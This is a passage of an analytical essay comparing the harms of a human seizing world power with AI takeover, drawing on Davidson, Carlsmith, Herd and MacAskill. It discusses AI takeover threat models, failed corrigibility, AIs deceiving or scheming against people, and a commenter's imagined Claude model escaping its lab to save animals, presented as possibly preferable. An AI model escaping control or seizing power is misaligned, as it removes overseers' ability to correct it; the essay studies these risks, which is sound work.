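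A ruler can also want people around without wanting them to be happy. The commenter who said that most of our desires are about other people gave two examples: getting unconditional love from someone, and having everyone cowering in fear. Other people have to exist for either desire to be satisfied, but being afraid is no way to flourish. Habryka thinks that Putin probably enjoys respect and adoration, which don't require his admirers to suffer. Ruthenis replied that people can get a different kick out of terrorizing others, and that many people like having an outgroup they are allowed to treat cruelly. A ruler with these tastes would keep people alive, but might make their lives worse than death. (Whether he would do this on a vast scale is a further question.)

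### Carlsmith's challenge

The floor argument could also fail for rulers who are neither cruel nor selfish. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether the fragility of value applies to humans too. If an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, a human whose values differ slightly from yours might ruin it as well.

The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen is *extremal Goodhart*, the idea that two sets of values can agree about familiar options and still disagree completely about the best option overall. Suppose Ann cares only about happiness and Ben cares about both happiness and freedom. They might agree about which real countries are best to live in, because freer countries also tend to be happier. But if a superintelligence searched every possible arrangement of matter for the happiest one, it might put everyone in a tank on a perfect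 drug, which would delight Ann but horrify Ben. More generally, the best world by one set of values may be no better by another set than a random arrangement of matter, which contains nothing of value.

This argument applies whether the superintelligence follows its own values or a person's. Carlsmith has friends who would endorse futures that Yudkowsky considers ruined, such as the endlessly repeated experience or one in which people live in simulations with no contact with reality. He also compares classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but given enough power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Even two classical utilitarians who define the best pleasure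 slightly differently might each consider the other's universe wasted.

People can share a nature without sharing goals. If Bob and Sally are both completely selfish, they have the same psychology but different goals, because each wants everything for themselves.

Taken to its limit, the idea that value is fragile would mean that you shouldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even your future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. But he argues that the usual assumptions about AI risk tend to lead to it unless we add something to prevent that.

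Anyone who fears an AI's values but trusts a human's faces a dilemma. If small differences in values ruin the future, almost any human ruler would ruin it by almost everyone else's standards. If they don't, an AI whose values came out slightly wrong might also preserve a lot. To trust humans but not AIs, we need a reason to think that humans are similar enough to each other and that AIs are too different from us. Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, and Carlsmith grants that AIs may start from much further away. He asks how much closer humans need to be, and nobody seems to know the answer.

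### Ways out of the dilemma

One possible answer is that humans would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its values, so an AI that reflects on its values could end up almost anywhere. Carlsmith replies that human reflection seems to have the same problem. Habryka allows that humans might diverge radically, and his argument requires only that most of them would end up somewhere good.

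The result could also depend on where the reflection starts. A superintelligence that worked out what suits human minds in general might disregard the differences between individuals, whereas starting from one ruler's values might preserve all his peculiarities. The ruler would choose the method, and he might not want one that ignored what makes him different.

Another answer is that selfish desires *saturate*, so a ruler who has all the palaces he could want may spend what is left on other people. One of Davidson's commenters described a common model in which people never stop wanting more, but each doubling of their wealth adds the same amount to their satisfaction. The implications for everyone else depend on how the ruler's concern for them grows. Suppose he has total resources R, keeps x for himself and gives y to others, so x + y = R.

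If his concern for others grows in proportion to what they get, he chooses x and y to maximize

ln x + wy

where w is how much weight he puts on others. He then keeps x = 1/w (provided R is larger than that), no matter how large R is. If R is a whole galaxy, nearly all of it goes to others, even if he cares about them only a little.

But his concern for others might level off too. If he puts 99 times as much weight on himself as on them, he maximizes

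99 ln x + ln y

and keeps 99 percent of everything, however much there is. So it isn't enough for his selfish desires to level off; his concern for others must keep growing as the number of people he could help increases. Carlsmith adds that if saturation makes human values safer, developers might be able to give AIs values that saturate as well.

He also suggests that the problem may have less to do with values than with the balance of power. People have never all shared the same values, and they manage to live together partly because nobody has the power to rearrange the universe. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that every new person has somewhat different values and slightly reduces your share of power, but you would probably not be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. Differences in values look much less frightening when many people share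 power, but this doesn't make a human takeover less worrying, because it would destroy that balance.

The remaining option is to say value isn't so fragile. Carlsmith thinks very many humans would do far better than an AI that wants only paperclips, because they wouldn't kill everyone and would make the future a nice place to live. This seems right, but if human rulers with quite different values could all create good futures, we can't assume that an AI would create a worthless one just because its values differ somewhat from ours.

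### How high is the floor?

A human ruler who preserved something of value might still preserve only a tiny fraction of what was possible. The forum post *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* defines a "Strong Utopia" as a future that achieves at least 95 percent of its potential value. A ruler could fall far short of that threshold even if many people in their world were happy.

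A ruler might let ten billion people live happily on Earth for as long as it lasts and never use the rest of the galaxy. If each of a hundred billion stars could have supported as many happy people for as long, he would have achieved one part in a hundred billion of the potential value. On the severity scale, where 100 means losing everything, his rule would score 99.999999999. If he instead gave other people 1 percent of the galaxy and used the rest for monuments to himself, a billion times as many people would live happily, but the score would still be 99.

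A ruler who protects only the Earth does no better on this scale than a misaligned AI that leaves people the Earth and does nothing of value elsewhere. Shared human nature would give human rule a large long-run advantage only if it made rulers want good lives for people far beyond those they know or have any use for.

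## What does a successful takeover reveal about the values of whoever took over?

Most people wish strangers well, at least mildly, but most people would never try to seize the world, and someone who did might not share the usual goodwill. A similar selection effect applies to AIs, because a model disposed to leave people in charge would not take over, whatever its other values. So we have to compare the kind of person and the kind of AI that would seize power, and the values of either could be far from average for their group.

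This matters for Davidson's argument because much of his optimism is about how the average AI compares with the average person.

### Two bell curves and a line

Davidson illustrates the problem with a graph of two bell curves, on which values get better from left to right. The human curve is fairly narrow, because we know roughly how much people vary. The AI curve is centred further to the right, because he expects AIs to be nicer, but it is much wider, because nobody knows what future AIs will want. A line marks how bad an agent's values have to be for it to seize power, so only the part of each curve to the left of the line matters. The AI curve stretches further in that direction. As he drew it, an AI that seized power would make worse use of the future than a human who did.

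Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose we score the goodness of values so that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of them between −1 and 1. AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (the usual bell curve), and only those below −1 seize power. That is about 16 percent of people and 25 percent of AIs. The average score of those who seize power is

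m − s × h/p

where m is the average of the whole group, s is its standard deviation, p is the share below the line, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the line. This gives:

- humans: 0 − 1 × 0.242/0.159 ≈ −1.5
- AIs: 1 − 3 × 0.319/0.252 ≈ −2.8

So although the AIs are better than the people on average, the AIs that seize power are worse than the people who do. This is because the AIs' values vary more widely. If the standard deviation of the AIs' values were also 1, the AIs that seized power would average about −1.4, slightly better than the humans who seized power.

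The line may also be in different places for people and AIs. A superhuman AI may find it very easy to get power, and might take it even with middling values. A takeover reveals less about the values of whoever took over when the temptation was stronger. If the line for AIs were at 1 instead of −1, half of them would seize power, and their values would again average about −1.4. They would take over more often, but that affects how likely a takeover is, not how bad it would be.

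### Bad values or a failure of corrigibility?

Davidson then corrects his own graph. He thinks whether you seize power depends mostly on how strongly you want to cooperate and respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on your long-term goals. He says all consequentialists, who judge actions purely by their results, want to take over, including those with excellent goals, because power helps to bring about almost any result. One commenter imagined a future Claude model that escapes its lab to save the animals, and thought humanity would be better off with it than with a typical power-hungry person who had an obedient superintelligence.

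If anything stops an AI from taking over, it is usually *corrigibility*, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown and not to seek power against its overseers. An AI takeover is therefore strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI corrigible. Davidson thinks it is only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good values, because corrigibility may be harder to instil. Being switched off would hinder almost any goal an AI might have, so corrigibility conflicts with the AI's other goals in a way that kindness may not.

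We can put this into the example by allowing power-seeking and bad values to come apart. The same shares of people and AIs seize power as before, but now they are the most power-seeking ones and not necessarily the worst. If the two traits have a correlation of 1, nothing changes. If the correlation is lower, the average values of those who seize power shift by the old amount multiplied by the correlation. Suppose it is 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AIs:

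- humans: 0 − 0.8 × 1.5 ≈ −1.2
- AIs: 1 − 0.3 × 3.8 ≈ −0.1

The ranking reverses again, and human takeover is worse. But the correlations are as invented as everything else in the example, and other choices give other answers:

| Correlation for humans | Correlation for AIs | Humans who seize power | AIs that seize power | Worse values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 | AIs |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 | AIs |
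| 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 | Humans |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 | AIs |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Humans |

If the correlation is 0.8 for humans, the two are equal when the correlation for AIs is a little under 0.6. Nobody has measured either correlation, and it isn't obvious how to do so.

A low correlation for AIs makes sense if developers train values and corrigibility separately and only one part goes wrong. But in experiments on emergent misalignment, training models on insecure code made them give bad answers about unrelated subjects, which suggests that one failure can spread to others. An AI that took over would probably also have deceived or attacked people, which a kind AI would be unlikely to do. For humans, a correlation of 0.8 could be too high. A person might seize power because he fears that a rival will do it first or believes he would rule well.

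Even after his correction, Davidson thinks that considering only the AIs that take over is a reason to worry more about AI takeover. But overall he leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse, partly because he thinks the same kind of selection could be very strong among humans.

### What kind of person gains power?

Davidson first wrote that people willing to take over are "likely dark triad", and later softened this to say they are more likely to have such traits. The *dark triad* is narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement), Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse). Psychologists call these three and sadism *dark traits*.

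Research on ordinary workplaces gives less support than one might expect to the idea that disagreeable people gain more power. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) measured the personalities of American students and, about 14 years later, asked them how much power they had in their organisations. In samples of 457 and 214 people, being one standard deviation more disagreeable was associated with only 0.045 and 0.020 standard deviations more power. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero, and the confidence intervals extended no higher than about 0.15. The equivalent figures for extraversion were about 0.25 and 0.24. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which increased their power, but they were also less generous, which seems to have reduced it by about as much.

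The results for dark traits are a little more worrying. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, a meta-analysis of 92 samples led by Karen Landay, found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Her colleague Marcus Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that people with these tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders", but that nothing suggested all executives are psychopaths. Narcissism is more clearly linked to leadership. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* notes that narcissists tend both to want to lead and to end up leading. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) found that extraversion can explain why they become leaders.

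Narcissism is also the trait in the triad least associated with a lack of empathy. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, another meta-analysis, found that affective empathy, which means sharing other people's emotions, had a correlation of −0.13 with narcissism, −0.29 with Machiavellianism and −0.35 with psychopathy. So the dark trait that best predicts who will lead is a rather poor guide to who doesn't care about people. Even psychopathy accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in affective empathy, which leaves room for many exceptions.

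If 0.05 were the right correlation for humans in the example, people who seized power would score about −0.1, hardly worse than average and about the same as the AIs at 0.3. But getting promoted is very different from overthrowing a government. Anderson cautions that his findings don't directly cover electoral politics, though he expects nasty politicians to have trouble keeping allies (Medical Xpress, 2020). A plotter with powerful AI might not need many allies. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, being intimidating could still help him, while being hated might do him little harm.

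Autocrats appear to have worse personalities than office managers. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, had more than 1,800 scholars rate 157 politicians from 81 elections, including 14 with autocratic tendencies, such as Putin and Erdoğan. The autocrats scored lower than the other politicians on agreeableness and emotional stability, and higher on the dark triad. In the University of Amsterdam (2020) summary, Nai and Toros describe the difference as consistent and often substantial. But scholars may rate a man's personality as worse because they know he has jailed his opponents. Power can also make people more disagreeable, so the autocrats may not have been like this before they gained it. Whether the personality or the power came first hardly matters for how a secure ruler behaves, but it does matter for predicting who will try to seize power.

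How a takeover happens also affects what kind of person or AI ends up in power. One of Davidson's commenters considered a developer that avoids using its AI for risky research but fails to stop others from stealing it. The thief would have to be able and willing to break into a large company or the American government, and the commenter expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover. With good security, the people in control of the AI would be much less alarming, but an AI that took over would still probably be willing to scheme against people.

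### Would a secure ruler still have reason to behave badly?

Even a person with strong dark traits often does harm because it gets him something. Davidson points out that someone who already leads the world, with advanced technology and plenty of everything, has less reason to mistreat others. He thinks the long-run outcome could therefore be better than the ruler's selfishness and narcissism would suggest. Habryka's defence of Putin's values relies on much the same idea.

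Someone who is merely ruthless may stop harming others once he no longer gains from it. A Machiavellian, for example, may stop lying to rivals once he has none. Someone who holds a grudge or thinks heretics deserve to suffer is less likely to stop, because winning lets him do what he wanted all along. A commenter on Davidson's note listed many motives for hurting people that don't depend on needing anything from them, including spite, envy, revenge and notions of justice. Sadism is another.

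Secure power also removes reasons to behave well. *How do Dark Triad traits predict workplace deviance?* compared workplaces by *power distance*, roughly how steep and accepted the hierarchy is. Narcissism was associated with more bullying where power distance was high, but with less where it was very low. A workplace survey is weak evidence about rulers, but a world with one unchallengeable ruler would have about as much power distance as possible. If narcissists restrain themselves mainly when others can resist them, a narcissistic ruler would be free of that restraint.

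The argument that a ruler would become kinder once he was secure depends on why he was cruel before. We could learn something about his motives from how he treated people who were no threat to him and had nothing he wanted, though would-be dictators often have good reason to be polite before the coup.

### If alignment is hard

None of this changes what some of Davidson's commenters expect of the AI. One already thinks that an AI capable of taking over would almost certainly have bad goals. An AI with almost any goal could behave well in training, so the commenter expects its goals to be close to random. On this view, we would learn from a takeover that companies had kept racing until they built an AI powerful enough to do it, but we wouldn't learn much about the AI's values, because we already expected them to be bad.

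Another invented example shows when this objection works. In a "hard" world, AI values average −3, and in an "easy" world they average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. As in the original graph, every AI with values below −1 seizes power.

A takeover reveals a lot about an AI's values in the easy world but almost nothing in the hard one. In the hard world, 98 percent of AIs seize power, and their values average about −3.06, barely below the starting average of −3. In the easy world, only 2 percent do, and their values average −1.4, far below the starting average of 1.

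But suppose we think the two worlds are equally likely. Before a takeover, we expect AI values to average −1. After one, we should be 98 percent sure that we live in the hard world, and our estimate should fall to about −3.0. The commenter is right that a takeover shouldn't surprise someone who is certain that alignment is hard. For everyone else, a takeover is strong evidence that alignment is hard and therefore that the AI's values are bad.

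People disagree widely about how hard alignment is. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes one way it could succeed, in which developers build AI agents about as trustworthy as the best people alive, then have them work out how to align much smarter systems. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* argues that we collectively don't know how hard alignment is and should spread our efforts across the possibilities.

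The difficulty of alignment also affects which takeover can happen. A would-be dictator needs AI that obeys him, and he may not be able to get it if alignment is hard. So we should expect human takeovers mostly in worlds where alignment is easier, and AI takeovers mostly in worlds where it is harder. If we compare all human takeovers with all AI takeovers, we are largely comparing different worlds, and no choice we make now would move us from one to the other.

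### Worlds where alignment barely fails

One of Davidson's commenters thought we should decide whether to work on alignment by comparing the average world where humans control AI with the average world where AI is in control. Someone replied that the worlds that matter are those where alignment only just succeeds or only just fails, since a little more work could change the outcome there. An AI that was almost aligned is more likely than the average misaligned AI to have kept some human values.

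Suppose there are 100 equally likely worlds. Whatever we do, alignment succeeds in 40 of them and fails in 50. In the other 10, it succeeds only if we do more work. AI takeover has a severity of 80 in the 50 worlds where alignment always fails. In the 10 where more work would help, the AI is nearly aligned, and the severity is 40. Without the extra work, AI takeovers have an average severity of (50 × 80 + 10 × 40)/60, or about 73.

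Now suppose that a human takeover with a severity of 60 follows whenever alignment succeeds. The alignment work then makes things worse, because in the 10 worlds it changes, it replaces an outcome of 40 with one of 60. Comparing the averages, 60 and 73, would wrongly suggest that the work is worthwhile. The example is deliberately pessimistic, since successful alignment needn't lead to a human takeover at all. The work would help if the severity after success averaged less than 40.

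The same reply added that alignment work might improve the values of AIs that take over anyway. If that work reduced the severity in the 50 hopeless worlds from 80 to 75, the total gain would be 250, more than the loss of 200 in the 10 worlds where it replaced AI takeover with human takeover.

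## Would rulers with secure power reflect on their values and reform?

A ruler who never had to fear losing power could spend decades or centuries thinking about what to do with it. If that made him wiser or kinder, the values he held when he seized power would matter much less than the ones he came to hold later. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) that rulers would usually improve in this way. He developed this argument in a month-long debate with a user called cousin_it, which they published as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*.

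Herd doesn't recommend dictatorship, and he would rather nobody built superintelligence until people understood it better. He mainly compares one secure ruler with a world where many people control dangerous AIs, not with AI takeover. But if he is right about how secure power affects people, human takeover is much less bad than it sounds.

### Why secure power might make people better

Herd thinks the vast majority of people, even most psychopaths, are "basically good", meaning that they wish others well more than they wish them harm. He also thinks that circumstances shape people's behavior and, over time, their character, and that competition and fear make people worse. Past rulers had plenty of both, since a king who lost his throne might die under torture along with his family. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safer than anyone in history, so Herd expects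 such a ruler's defensive instincts to fade. Herd grants that power and corruption have gone together so far, but he blames the struggle for power and thinks secure power "purifies".

Like Davidson and Habryka, Herd thinks that much past cruelty had a practical purpose. Russian nobles exploited their serfs because freeing them would have been ruinous, and Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese to get rubber. (The serfdom example is weak evidence, because Herd says that everything he knows about late serfdom came from asking two AI models.) Other disasters came from ignorance. One Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production later collapsed. Herd thinks that famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has. A superintelligence could give a ruler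 both wealth and accurate information, and he could then make all his subjects richer than kings while giving up almost nothing himself.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 percent. It matters a lot which end of that range is right. Suppose a good outcome has a severity of 20, because the ruler wastes some of the galaxy, and a horrible one has a severity of 1,000. Raising the chance of a horrible outcome from 1 to 10 percent then raises the average severity from about 30 to 118, which is worse than losing everything.

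A commenter on Herd's post compared its argument to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". On this view, good people are the ones who won't hurt others even when it's a little tempting, so a noble who ruined families for a modest profit has already shown how little he cared about them. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive. Even without that motive, a ruler who cares so little about others might still harm them for some other small gain, such as a better view from his palace.

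In the debate, cousin_it pointed out that Leopold treated Belgians well while he was treating the Congolese horribly, and concluded that abuse depends mostly on how much more power the ruler has than his subjects. But Leopold also had more to gain from abusing the Congolese, so the case also fits Herd's view. The treatment of Native Americans is harder for Herd to explain, because settlers didn't need their labour and pushed them aside anyway. Herd says the settlers wanted land, which a ruler with a galaxy wouldn't be short of. cousin_it replies that such a ruler might prefer to give the space to new creatures he had designed himself.

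The two also explain famines differently. According to cousin_it, famines killed many millions in India under British rule and stopped after independence. If so, the colonial government both lacked knowledge and didn't answer to the people who were starving, and a superintelligence would not fix the second problem.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of Forethought's Better Futures essays, reports that today's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year. That is about 6 percent of the $800 billion their wealth would earn annually at a 5 percent return, so great wealth evidently doesn't lead people to give most of it away. But 6 percent of a galaxy would be far more than everyone on Earth could use. That is fairly reassuring for people now alive and rather bad news for the long-run future, since the rulers would keep the rest.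 *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* also suggests that abundance could leave most people all right even under an extreme dictatorship.

### Would he ask for the truth, and would he get it?

Herd expects that a secure ruler will hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and will ask his AI whether they have a point. Current AIs flatter their users, but Herd thinks one capable of taking over the world would have to be very good at telling truth from wishful thinking, so it would flatter the ruler only if he told it to. He would remember giving that order, whereas people who deceive themselves usually don't notice they are doing it.

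cousin_it thinks a ruler wouldn't accept an honest AI in the first place. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, and cousin_it sees a modern example in the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. With a yes-man AI, a ruler could drift into a world of his own where other people seem less important or less real. Herd concedes some of this in a footnote: leaders attract flatterers, people tend to double down on bad decisions, and someone who avoids painful questions may well tell his AI to avoid them too.

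A ruler could get his AI to mislead him without asking it to lie. One commenter imagined a ruler who would never torture anyone but gives bad people "incentives" to improve. If the incentives make their lives hell, he reasons, that is their own free choice. He then asks his AI to rephrase the policy so that he feels good about it. Herd answered that the incentives could be pleasant, and the commenter replied that Herd had already started to make the idea easier to accept.

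A ruler might also never start reflecting on their values. Another commenter argued that moral progress usually comes from hardship and discontent, and that a superintelligence could supply endless distractions from both. The commenter compared such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and whose mind matures only if he requests it. Whether he grew up well would depend on his whims.

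Herd could reply that a ruler has all the time in the world, so even a small daily chance of asking would add up. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per day, he will probably ask within a century (the probability is about 97 percent). But the same commenter pointed out that he might make some other request first, one that changes him so much that he will never ask. He might, for example, order his AI to protect his faith from doubt. If *a* is the daily chance that he asks for help in improving his values and *b* is the daily chance that he closes off the possibility, then

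chance that he asks first ≈ a / (a + b)

If *b* is 3 in 10,000, he has only a 25 percent chance of asking before he locks himself in, however long he lives. So a long reign helps only if he is unlikely to lock himself in. Herd thinks a man with secure power is unlikely to do so, because he would be giving up some of his own freedom.

Herd replied to this commenter that he doesn't expect anyone to change their values, and that a ruler who cares even slightly more about people's wellbeing than about their suffering only has to tell his AI to make life better for them. Unlike the argument about purification, this one relies on the ruler's goodwill at the start, so it depends on what kind of person seizes power.

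Someone else doubted that power would make a ruler feel safe. Many people today are physically secure but still worry about what others think of them, and a dictator with the same worry might reshape his subjects' culture to keep their good opinion. Herd called this a good point, but thought social worries were much milder than the fear of torture. He added that the simplest way to be popular is to give people what they want. That's true for a politician, but a ruler with a superintelligence could also control what people hear about him.

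### Would reflection lead to good values?

Herd uses "purify" to mean that a ruler's values would become more coherent. He says this is very good if those values are good on balance and very bad if they aren't. Suppose a ruler believes that heretics deserve punishment but spares his heretical cousin. When he notices the inconsistency, he could pardon all the heretics or punish his cousin too, and coherence alone gives him no reason to choose one over the other.

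Herd expects most people to end up as something like libertarian utilitarians, who keep a lot for their own projects but want everyone else to be free and happy. One commenter found this far too specific, since an AI could just as truthfully tell a ruler that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Christian. The ruler's final values may therefore depend on which ideas the AI brings to his attention. The commenter also compared Herd's confidence that nobody would choose a dull future forever to a Christian's confidence that everyone must eventually turn to God.

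MacAskill and Moorhouse ask more generally whether most people with power would come to see what is truly good and want to promote it. If so, they note, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a great future. A surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think such wide agreement is unlikely.

People already agree that health and wealth are good, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these are useful for almost any goal. As with Ann and Ben, who agreed about real countries but not about the best possible world, the agreement may end once technology can give people exactly what they value. People may also agree today only because they haven't thought for long, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

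Some moral agreement comes from social pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A world ruler would face no such pressure. Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it seems, because modern people judge it by modern values. Where that progress came from oppressed groups speaking up for themselves, it offers little hope to beings that can't, such as chickens or digital minds designed never to complain.

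MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider whether there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, as *moral realism* holds. If there are, careful thinkers might discover them. But the truths could seem so alien that a ruler wouldn't care about them, or he might avoid learning them in case he started to care. If there are no such truths, different people have no particular reason to reach the same answer. Either way, a superintelligent adviser helps only a ruler who wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Most people want particular things instead. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong.

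If people don't converge, MacAskill and Moorhouse see more hope in trade. People who want an ordinary human utopia could have the Milky Way while utilitarians took the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. But such trade requires many different people to hold power. If 1 person in 10,000 would reach the right values through reflection, a lone ruler has a 0.01 percent chance of being that person, whereas a group of 10,000 randomly chosen powerholders has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that, for this purpose alone, the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to a million. So if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a single ruler would need considerable luck to produce a near-ideal future through reflection, though he could still produce a pleasant one.

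### Would a misaligned AI reflect any better?

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities for who would converge on the right values after ideal reflection: hardly anyone, humans but not AIs or aliens, or a fair share of all three. The third could be true because the arguments for the right values are better, or because having good experiences reveals that they are good. Many people believe the second, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is the least plausible. If the right values are a narrow target, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to them, and anything that could might well work on AIs too.

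Reflection clearly favours human rulers over misaligned AI only in the second case. If hardly anyone converges, a human may still start out closer to values we'd recognise, but reflection doesn't add to that advantage and may erode it. If convergence is broad, an AI that reflected could reach the same good values as a person.

But a misaligned AI might not want to reflect. An AI that wants to make paperclips has a reason to protect that goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if it lost interest in them. Human rulers have the same kind of reason to protect their goals, but people's wishes often conflict, which gives them a reason to reflect. An AI with consistent preferences would have fewer conflicts, while Davidson's AI with many half-learned drives would have more. If that AI had learned from human writing, it might resolve them in ways that people would respect.

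Unlike a ruler who never asks, an AI would already know the arguments for changing its values, but it might not be persuaded by them. One prediction in the discussion of *A question I was thinking about the other evening* was that an AI would probably kill everyone, but that if it didn't, the future would probably be nice, though perhaps too conservative, with people held to the morality of the twenty-first century. An AI that created such a future would have decent values but no interest in improving them.

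### Who would make fewer ruinous mistakes?

Even a ruler with good values could accidentally destroy what he cares about. Davidson thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make a disastrous mistake involving threats, binding commitments or dangerous technology. An AI able to take over the world would probably be better than any person at foreseeing the consequences of its decisions.

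Threats show how much harm such a mistake could do. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, both are worse off than if she had never made it. On views that give extra weight to suffering, carrying out even a few threats like this could cancel out most of the future's value. Commitments are dangerous because AI might be able to enforce them indefinitely, so a promise a ruler made in anger in his first year could still bind everyone long after he regretted it.

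The ruler would have a superintelligence and could ask it before doing anything risky, which would help him avoid mistakes of fact. If the AI was good, he wouldn't believe a party chief who promised to triple meat production, or start a dangerous experiment thinking it was safe.

AI advice works less well when the ruler dislikes it. Suppose he makes 1,000 dangerous decisions and follows his AI's advice on 990 of them. If each of the other 10 carries a 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. He could avoid this by letting the AI decide everything, but then he would no longer rule in the areas that mattered most. He might also be reckless. An adviser can't correct him if he understands that getting something he badly wants carries a 1 percent risk of destroying the world and he accepts that risk.

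Davidson's argument seems right for a ruler who insists on having the last word, but it's weaker for one who asks for advice early and usually follows it. It's also weaker if the AI that took over was only a little smarter than people and acted in a hurry to avoid being replaced by its developers. And competence is an advantage only if the AI has worthwhile goals, because it would also help an AI whose goal was to fill the galaxy with paperclips.

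### Could anyone else reform the regime?

If the ruler won't change, his subjects might try to change the regime. Even in the worst societies today, people could in theory rise up together. A commenter on *A question I was thinking about the other evening* thought superhuman AI might remove this option, no matter who controlled it. Strikes and mutinies work only against someone who needs workers and soldiers. A LessWrong post, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, compares states that no longer rely on income taxes to today's oil states, which tend to be badly governed.

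cousin_it hopes that small AIs in many hands would at least help people resist on a small scale. Herd thinks resistance would be futile. A ruler's superintelligence could control information so well that nobody's sacrifice would inspire others, and the only open question would be how much force the ruler needed. If a ruler has truly lasting and unchecked control, Herd is probably right, because he could also take the small AIs away.

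Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) therefore concentrates on what people could do beforehand. It suggests communication tools that are hard to censor, AI advisers for ordinary citizens, and major laws that lapse unless someone renews them. A ruler could undo these measures after a coup, so they would mostly help by making a coup harder or giving people time to reverse a partial one.

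If the founder ever died, an heir could be kinder. But the founder would probably choose the heir, and an AI that still followed the founder's original instructions might block any reforms. To overthrow the ruler, a rival would need a superintelligence that matched the ruler's, or access to the ruler's own, and the rival would also be someone willing to seize power over the world.

People who prefer human takeover still say that it keeps reform possible, since it is more likely to leave people alive. The value of that possibility depends on how likely survivors are to win reform. Suppose people survive 95 percent of human takeovers and 50 percent of AI takeovers, and that survivors have a 2 percent chance of winning reform in either case. Reform then follows 1.9 percent of human takeovers and 1 percent of AI takeovers, so the higher survival rate adds less than one percentage point. If survivors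 had a 40 percent chance, the figures would be 38 and 20 percent, a difference of 18 points. Survivors would be unlikely to have such a high chance if they had to rise up against a superintelligence. They would probably have to persuade whoever controlled it, and a human ruler who allowed free speech and listened to his critics might give them a real chance.

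## Would a ruler's values survive enhancement, uploading and indefinitely long rule?

The hope that a human ruler would preserve something of value depends on him wanting company and loving at least a few people. It also depends on him staying human, but a superintelligence could enable him to live for thousands of years, edit his own brain and eventually run as software. Any of these could change what he wants. *Value drift* is change in an agent's values over time that the agent didn't choose or wouldn't have endorsed beforehand. If a ruler's values drifted far enough, we could predict little about the future he would create from the fact that he started out human.

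One of Davidson's commenters imagined Elon Musk making himself emperor of known space using Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and Grok, his AI company's chatbot. The commenter asked how likely Musk's "transhuman form" was to want something good, bad, or just alien and weird.

Machine-learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike those they trained on, and Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, suspects that human values have the same weakness. If so, even an AI that is trying to help could corrupt them by accident. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a human as a badly designed AI that has passed safety tests only "for a very narrow distribution of inputs", and ruling a galaxy for ten thousand years is well outside that range.

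### How a ruler could stop being human

A longer life would probably alter a ruler less than enhancement or uploading, since his brain could stay much as it was. But some concern for others depends on expecting to die, which gives a ruler a reason to care about his successors and about how people will remember him. Unless he extended his friends' lives too, he would outlive those who knew him as an equal before the coup, and after 200 years everyone he met would have grown up as his subject. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill writes that long life also gives rulers a stronger selfish motive to entrench themselves, because they would enjoy their power for longer.

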